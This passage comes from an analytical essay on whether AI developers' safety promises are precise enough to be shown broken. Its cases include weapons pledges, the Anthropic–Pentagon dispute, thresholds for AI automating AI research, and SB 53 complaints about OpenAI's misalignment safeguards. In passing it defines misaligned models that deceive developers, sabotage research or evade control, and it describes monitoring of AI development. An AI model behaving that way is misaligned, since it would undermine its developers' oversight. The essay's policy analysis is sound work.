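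The text contains a wish, a reason for not publishing some research and an account of one past decision. None of these is a promise about future models, although a reader could easily conclude from them that Anthropic meant to stay behind its rivals.

The stronger version of the accusation rests on private conversations. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than rival models on most common tests, several people, including an early investor, recalled the company's leaders telling them that it would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. They may well be right, and anyone who invested money or took a job because of such an assurance has a real grievance. But outsiders can't check the exact words, how long the assurance was supposed to last or what "meaningfully" meant. The statement "You can't do safety from second place" is hard to reconcile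 with the company's tone in 2023. That is evidence that the company changed its mind or lacked candour at one time or the other, not that it broke a commitment.

### What would count against a race to the top?

Amodei's strategy is difficult to test because it includes being at the frontier. Faster chips, larger computing deals and more automated research all help a company stay there, so the company can use the strategy to justify almost any amount of spending on capabilities. Comparing lists of good and bad deeds doesn't help much, since there is no common unit for comparing a chip team with a blocked bioweapon.

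The strategy does imply, however, that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices because Anthropic adopted them. The best recent evidence for this prediction concerns outside evaluators, where both the order of events and the link between them are clear. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the sort of access employees have. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors.

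Safety frameworks are weaker evidence. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and most of its rivals followed, but sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to write one. Dubach argues more generally in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why companies' frameworks look alike.

It would count against the strategy if rivals responded to Anthropic's more capable models by speeding up but ignored its safeguards. It would also count against it if Anthropic weakened a safeguard to keep its position and rivals then cited this as a reason to weaken theirs, since a leading company's bad example should spread the same way as its good one. Researchers could look for both patterns by recording which companies adopted or dropped each practice, when, and what reasons they gave.

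It would also count against the strategy if Anthropic never gave up competitive ground when safety required it. Amodei offered an answer in November 2026, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are, and said that no incident had prompted it.

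If the delay happened as he described, it was a real sacrifice and is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone. But outsiders can't see the original schedule, and large projects often run late for other reasons. The evaluators inside the company may be able to check. His account would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had published the higher standard and its planned start date for training before the delay.

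### Two weapons promises from 2018

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it, including DeepMind, its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Elon Musk. Unlike the Asilomar principles, the pledge is worded as a promise that "we will neither participate in nor support" such weapons. A month earlier Google, which owned DeepMind, had included weapons in a published list of AI applications it would not pursue.

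| | The 2018 pledge | Google's 2018 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Each organisation and person who signed | Google |
| What they promised | To "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of the weapons | To "not design or deploy" AI in the listed areas |
| Which weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons | "Weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury |

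The pledge covers more kinds of involvement than Google's clause, but fewer kinds of weapons. A company that wrote AI software for a missile that a soldier aims and fires would break Google's clause but not the pledge, because the missile isn't autonomous. A company that sold an ordinary image-recognition service to a maker of autonomous attack drones would arguably break the pledge by supporting the drones' development. But it wouldn't have designed a weapon, and Google, in that position, could say that the customer did the deploying.

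Both promises name who is bound and use "will", so they do much better on the six questions than Asilomar principle 18. A signatory who advertised a fully autonomous killer drone would break the pledge on any reading. Cases involving general-purpose technology, which most of the signatories make, are harder to judge because "support" has no clear limit and the pledge names nobody to interpret it.

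### Was Google's clause broken while it was in force?

Google wrote the clause after about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. It decided not to renew the contract but let it run until March 2019, so the work and the clause overlapped for about nine months. Google had said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Whether finding objects in drone footage "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the military does with the results, which Google's engineers may not have known.

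Later accusations were mostly about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter, later reported by TIME, objecting to Google's military ties and arguing that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturing went against its AI principles. They overstated what the principles ruled out, because Google had said when it published them that it would keep working with governments and militaries in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

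Google answered that it complied with its principles and that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud. It said the work was "not directed at" sensitive or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. This describes the purpose of the contract but doesn't establish what the customers did. A cloud service's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone, but the clause also covered a technology's principal "implementation", and a critic could argue that this means how a particular customer uses it.

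The most specific allegation came out after Google had dropped the clause. In February 2026 the Washington Post reported on a former employee's complaint to the US securities regulator. According to the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's support staff in July 2024 to help make Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial footage, and staff made suggestions and ran tests. The name on the request matched that of an employee of an Israeli military contractor.

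Google denied breaking its principles. It said that its staff had given ordinary help-desk answers, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The low spending is relevant to how much harm resulted, but the clause set no minimum amount of use. A better argument for Google is that the clause refers to designing or deploying weapons, which is quite different from answering a customer's question. The complainant could reply that helping a military contractor spot soldiers from the air is close to what the clause was meant to prevent.

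The published evidence doesn't establish a breach. The support records and usage logs would show what the staff did and perhaps what the customer was building. If the software was choosing targets, the complainant would have a strong case. If it was doing general surveillance, an adjudicator would have to decide what counts as "directly facilitate", and Google's principles didn't provide for one.

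Google removed its clause on weapons on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google thus used the race to lead in AI as a reason to drop a promise about weapons. It made the change publicly, on a known date, and had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, so the change broke no promise in the text. Employees who had joined Google because of the clause could still reasonably feel let down.

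The announcement didn't mention the pledge that DeepMind and Hassabis had signed, which has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure. DeepMind has since merged with another Google research group, and it is unclear whether the pledge applies to the merged division. The merger doesn't raise the same question about Hassabis, because he signed as an individual.

### Writing the limit into a contract

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about limits on how the Pentagon, as a customer, could use Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which used Claude on its classified networks. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei,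 wrote that the company's contracts had never included either use.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. This is a fair objection, since elected governments normally set military policy. Anthropic could fairly reply that a supplier may choose what it sells. Both sides evidently thought the wording mattered enough to dispute it.

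Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The 2018 pledge describes them almost identically. But Amodei objected to them on the grounds that current AI isn't reliable enough. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. A signatory of the pledge could hardly make that offer, because it would mean participating in the weapons' development. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was not an original signatory.

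When Anthropic held to its position, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. These cases were about whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing, so no court had to decide whether anyone had used Claude in an autonomous weapon.

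OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published some of the wording. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". So the limit is only as strict as those rules. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so that the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its policy.

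Unlike the 2018 pledge and Google's clause, a contract gives each side standing to complain and a court that can interpret the wording. But the public can't enforce these terms or inspect classified operations, and the two parties can agree to change the terms. On the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to enact such limits.

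## When does AI that improves itself breach a published limit?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The Asilomar principles and the leading companies' policies all allow RSI, but they attach conditions to it or name a point at which new duties begin. A critic therefore has to show that a company reached that point and then failed to do what it had promised.

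### Asilomar principle 22

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for any AI "designed to recursively self-improve" or to copy itself, if this "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The principle permits self-improvement, so using AI to build better AI doesn't by itself violate it.

The words "designed to" are ambiguous. On a narrow reading, the principle doesn't cover Claude, because Anthropic designed it to write code and answer questions for customers, and its own researchers happen to use it too. But one could also treat Anthropic's models, researchers and computers as a single system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, its core business plan. If that is right, the larger system is designed to improve itself. The word "self" is also ambiguous,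 because Claude mostly helps to build its successors and doesn't rewrite itself.

The words "could lead to" require only a possibility, but "rapidly increasing" is vague. The principle gives no pace for comparison, and AI models were already improving quickly when people did nearly all the work.

The duty itself depends on what "strict" means. A laboratory that let AI agents start training runs with no logs, limits or human review would break the principle on any reading. A laboratory that logs everything but has people review only a tenth of the logs is much harder to judge. "Strict" could mean doing more than competitors do, doing everything technically possible, or doing enough to make the risk small. A laboratory could have the tightest controls in the industry and still fall far short of making the risk small.

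In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a more precise limit, that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. An engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes in one morning has explicitly approved each of them, but probably hasn't reviewed them carefully.

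Clymer and colleagues suggested their own threshold, under which AI has automated most of a laboratory's research when giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This comparison is easy to picture, but no company will do both to test it. Clymer and colleagues called their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

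### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a much more specific clause. In version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it determines that either:

1. its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five; or
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

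For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. It compares that rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

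Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold improvement a year, or ninefold progress overall. Two years at that rate make 81-fold progress, so a company that achieves 81-fold progress in one year has doubled its rate.

This is a far higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years, so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra, who works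 at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, puts the necessary boost to labour at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because new ideas become harder to find.

Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code therefore doesn't show that the company had met the threshold. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated from the same figure that researchers' output had more than doubled, but noted that some colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, the overall rate of progress could have fallen well short of doubling.

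### The year nobody can observe

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models improve by 2 units this year with AI's help, and that its best pace before AI helped was 1 unit a year. The company has also hired people and bought chips, so AI may not account for the whole doubling. If the company would have made 1.0 units of progress this year without AI, then AI sped up progress by a factor of 2.0. If the new people and chips alone would have raised progress to 1.4 units, the factor is only 2 divided by 1.4, or about 1.4. Nobody can observe which figure is right, because the company can't repeat the year without AI.

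| | Best past pace without AI | This year's pace without AI (unobserved) | Actual pace this year | Speed-up over the past | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Case B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Case C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Case A meets the doubling condition. Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 so that cases like C, in which progress would have slowed without AI but instead stays steady, do not count. Its reason was that a steady trend might simply continue. In the same note, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

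Case B depends on what "the rate we'd expect" means. Progress has doubled if it means the pace that the old trend predicts, but not if it means what this year's staff and chips would have achieved without AI. The first reading fits the rest of the clause better, because Anthropic separately requires automation to account for a substantial part of the doubling. That requirement would add little if the comparison had already removed the effect of staff and chips. But the second reading is also natural, and an auditor who knew every number in the table would still have to choose between them.

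### METR's estimate

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data, which gave it more evidence than most outsiders have. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a finding that AP (2026) and others reported widely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

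The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true acceleration in capabilities could plausibly be between about 1.3 and 3 times.

The result also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This 1.4 is unrelated to the one in the example. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be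 less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

dprkay's Shortform (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph with different trend lines. A one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the points quite well. The exercise is informal and uses only a few data points, but it matters because Anthropic's threshold requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further, and a single jump might not repeat.

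METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI's own speed-up is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. As in case B, Anthropic has doubled its past pace but not the pace it would have had without AI.

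Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the clause compares current progress only with the fastest pace before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate supports her conclusion on that reading but falls short of the threshold on the other. She had not seen the redacted evidence, which might strengthen her case, but she could not have learned from it which comparison Anthropic meant.

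METR was more hesitant. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

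The review also supports a complaint about candour. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The sentence is therefore accurate, but a reader would hardly guess from it how close the figure was to 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's stated policy is that these reports should be "direct, candid, and informative", and a critic could fairly argue that this sentence fell short. METR (2026) had already criticised the previous report, from February, for drawing a conclusion about automated research that its evidence didn't adequately support. The evidence included a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing.

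### Three statements in nine days

Anthropic filed its original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It then made three statements about the threshold that seem to contradict one another.

| Date | Document | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The company's near future |
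| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | One model |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold | The company's rate of progress, including what it expects from future models |

All three statements can be true, as Zinner explains for the last two. Suppose Anthropic's models up to Mythos 5.2 show progress at 1.8 times the old rate, and the company expects its next models to raise this to 2.3 times. The system card can then be correct that Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold, and the second amendment can be correct that Anthropic has, because the policy counts a doubling that the company "expects" as well as one it observes. The first amendment is also correct if Anthropic was still working on its forecast on 2 November.

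Including expectations is sensible because a company that waited for proof would begin its precautions late. Benchmark scores show how good a model is only after the research that produced it is over. Anthropic warned in the original prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had occurred before.

But "expect" has no probability or time limit attached. A company that thinks progress will double in 2030 expects it to double, and so does one that puts the chance at 51%. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it. The forecasts were among the material that METR couldn't publish. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, although Anthropic promised further reports in the filing.

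Anthropic deserves some credit for making the determination, since it could have waited for firmer evidence under the wording. But it also had a commercial reason, because a company whose research is speeding up may well attract investors. METR's estimate suggests the determination was at least reasonable.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold breaks no promise. It is a trigger for other duties, and the important question is how demanding those are.

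Anthropic's policy lists five things the company will do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
- test its models systematically for signs of bad goals or behaviour;
- get its own staff to find weaknesses in its safeguards better than participants in its reward scheme for outsiders can;
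- publish reports on all of this, subject to outside review.

The policy gives no dates for these items. It refers readers to a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Another column of the same table lists what every frontier developer should do at this point, including making a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

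The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei's estimate that the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart makes this situation unlikely. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safety measures are weaker than theirs. This duty no longer applies if even one of those competitors is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and a critic could show a breach only by proving that nobody considered it.

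The duty to get an outside review is firmer, but the November statements leave unclear when it applies. Anthropic must complete a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold as a company, but has not attributed this to any existing model. Read literally, the requirement may not apply until a future model crosses the threshold. But its purpose is to get an independent opinion when the risk rises, which suggests it should apply now.

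Outsiders can check Anthropic's reporting duty without any such argument. Anthropic promised a new risk report every three to six months, and each must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The last report came out in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027.

### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI and Google have also published thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's current threshold with the most demanding measure of pace in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and the measure in Google's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025).

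| | Pace required | Compared with | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, observed or expected | The expected pace and the best past pace, without significant help from AI | Security research, monitoring and reports, with a delay only in limited cases |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
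| Google | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | A recommended level of security |

OpenAI's baseline is easier to use than Anthropic's because people can look up what happened in 2024. But OpenAI's framework required the model to be "causing" the improvement, so someone would still have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. The term "generational" is also vague, though OpenAI gave the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example.

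The same facts can lead to different results under different policies. If AI doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have met its threshold, OpenAI would be well short of its fivefold threshold, and Google would have to decide whether a doubling is substantial. OpenAI also had a lower threshold, which a model would meet by helping each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. By Cotra's arithmetic, a company would probably have passed that threshold long before its progress doubled. Only OpenAI's higher threshold came with an unconditional halt, and it was the hardest to reach.

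### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's share offering, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

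The nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included Nobel laureates as well as Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. People who disagree so much about AI probably couldn't have agreed on a more detailed charge. The statement doesn't cite a clause of any policy or define a safe AI company, so it would itself do poorly on the six questions.

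The supporting case in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is more specific.

| Charge | Evidence offered | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but builds it | Its warnings of 2023 and 2026, a leaked investor presentation, its prospectus and METR's estimate | Inconsistency with public warnings |
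| It is close to "dramatically accelerated progress" | The threshold in its own policy, as cited in the prospectus | Cites a written clause, but meeting the threshold isn't a breach |
| It abandoned promises to pause and removed "tripwires" | The changes to its policy in 2026 | Cites written promises that Anthropic had withdrawn |
| It weakened efforts to regulate AI | Its position on a California bill and its own draft federal bill | Inconsistency with public calls for regulation |
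| Its head of alignment puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% | His own words | Inconsistency between beliefs and conduct |

Only the second and third charges refer to written commitments. The third concerns Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirm that the old version contained a commitment to pause. But the word "tripwires" needs qualifying, because the new version still has a threshold for automated research. It no longer has a general promise to stop when the company reaches that threshold without adequate safeguards. "Quietly" is also a weak description of this change, which Anthropic published with a summary of its reasons, and better fits the determination of 10 November.

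The Future of Life Institute drew up Asilomar principle 22, the best-known general statement on AI that improves itself, but doesn't invoke it against Anthropic. Anthropic was founded four years after the Asilomar conference and made no promise there. Even if it had, the institute would have had to argue that Anthropic's measures weren't "strict", and the institute's case contains almost nothing about those measures.

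The charge of inconsistency is still serious. The institute quotes Amodei's warning from September 2026 that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Within weeks, Anthropic was telling investors how much AI was accelerating its research. Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses the company's executives of wearing "two faces". Readers can check both sets of quotations and form a view without access to Anthropic's records.

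Anthropic argues in its published policy that stopping alone could make things worse. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option" of slowing or pausing frontier development, with a way to verify that the leading laboratories had all slowed down. On this view, a company can warn about the race and keep competing in it without hypocrisy. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a prediction about what rivals would do, and it would justify nearly any pace as long as someone less careful was close behind. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

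In *We must pressure AI companies* (September 2026), Brakel called on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for a new limit, and didn't accuse anyone of breaking an existing one. He wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. A company could plainly breach such a limit by carrying on as before, though somebody would have to decide how much self-improvement the limit allowed and when the research was complete.

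## Does a law that binds companies to their own safety policies make violations provable?

Hardly any of the promises discussed so far had anyone to rule on whether they were broken. California changed this for the largest AI developers on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring them to follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded companies after the Paris summit, has since twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Both accusations remain unresolved, but not mainly for lack of evidence, since they rest largely on documents OpenAI published. SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, but it still allows promises that can be read in more than one way.

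### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

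| Duty | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | "Comply with" whatever it contains | Whatever the framework sets |
| Report on each new model | Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played, and other steps taken under the framework | Before or at the same time as deployment |
| Explain changes | Publish the new version and "a justification" | Within 30 days of a material change |
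| Be honest | Make no "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Always |
| Report incidents | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery |

A company that violates one of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can complain but can't sue.

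The second duty closes most of the gaps that protected Google in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has a deadline, and the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. The Act makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have claimed this exception for its "experimental" release, but the claim would have been hard to defend for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

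The first duty is different because SB 53 itself settles only two of the six questions, who must act and who decides. The company's framework has to settle the rest: what the company must do, what triggers the duty, the deadline, and what would show a breach. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models internally, but sets no minimum for how strict or precise the approach must be.

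SB 53 does much more about evidence that companies keep private. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Employees who work on safety risks can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it.

The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. A company that sincerely misreads its own policy could therefore be liable for breaking the policy but not for misleading the public.

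The Act also allows a company to weaken its safety framework. The company must justify each material change, but the Act doesn't specify what counts as a good justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summarised the Act's requirement as adopting a plan of your choice and being honest about it.

### What a "High" rating triggers

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's charge that this rating required special safeguards that OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, SB 53.

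The dispute is about two neighbouring cells of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks that come with a High rating and the next lists the safeguards. For cybersecurity, the relevant entries are:

- **Risk:** "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get round OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.
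- **Safeguard:** "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as set out in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment".

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Internal deployment means use inside OpenAI. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack.

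OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" that this wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. The Midas Project read the safeguard entry literally, as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cyber capability.

| High cyber capability? | Long-range autonomy? | Safeguards needed, on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards needed, on OpenAI's reading |
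|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The readings differ only in the second row, which is where OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex.

The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguard entry already contains one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI evidently included conditions there when it wanted them, and it didn't include autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, also lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it adds the word "probably".

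Appendix C.2, which the entry cites, also supports the Midas Project's reading. It lists several claims that OpenAI could establish to show that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. This makes sense if every High cyber model needs the safeguards and a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement. On OpenAI's reading, a model without autonomy would not have needed the safeguards in the first place. The claim would then have had very little use, because cybersecurity is the only category for which the table requires misalignment safeguards.

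OpenAI's reading still has some support. The risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and the danger it describes arises when cyber skill and autonomy occur together. It is reasonable to read a rule in light of its purpose, as the court did with Burr's chicken coop. OpenAI could also point out that the safeguards appear under the heading "safeguard guidelines", though the entry begins with "Require".

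A second table in the framework can support either side. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. Read alone, that sentence would cover GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it was autonomous. But the sentence is in a column of responses to autonomy, so it may apply only to models that have that capability.

The clause has two readings that give opposite verdicts, though the Midas Project's is clearly the better one. Nathan Calvin of Encode slightly overstated the clause's clarity when he wrote on X that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, as did Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler, who agreed, according to Gallagher's report for the Midas Project. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but it's uncertain whether a California court would treat a safety framework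 the same way when a penalty is at stake.

Before the dispute began, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had reached the more radical conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework gives them some support. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can act without its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework. If those powers let the leadership waive a safeguard, it hardly matters which reading of the table is right, because SB 53 would only require OpenAI to follow a procedure when it decides which safeguards to apply.

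### Judging autonomy by proxy

A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no direct way to measure. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these proxies, and that its own experts agreed.

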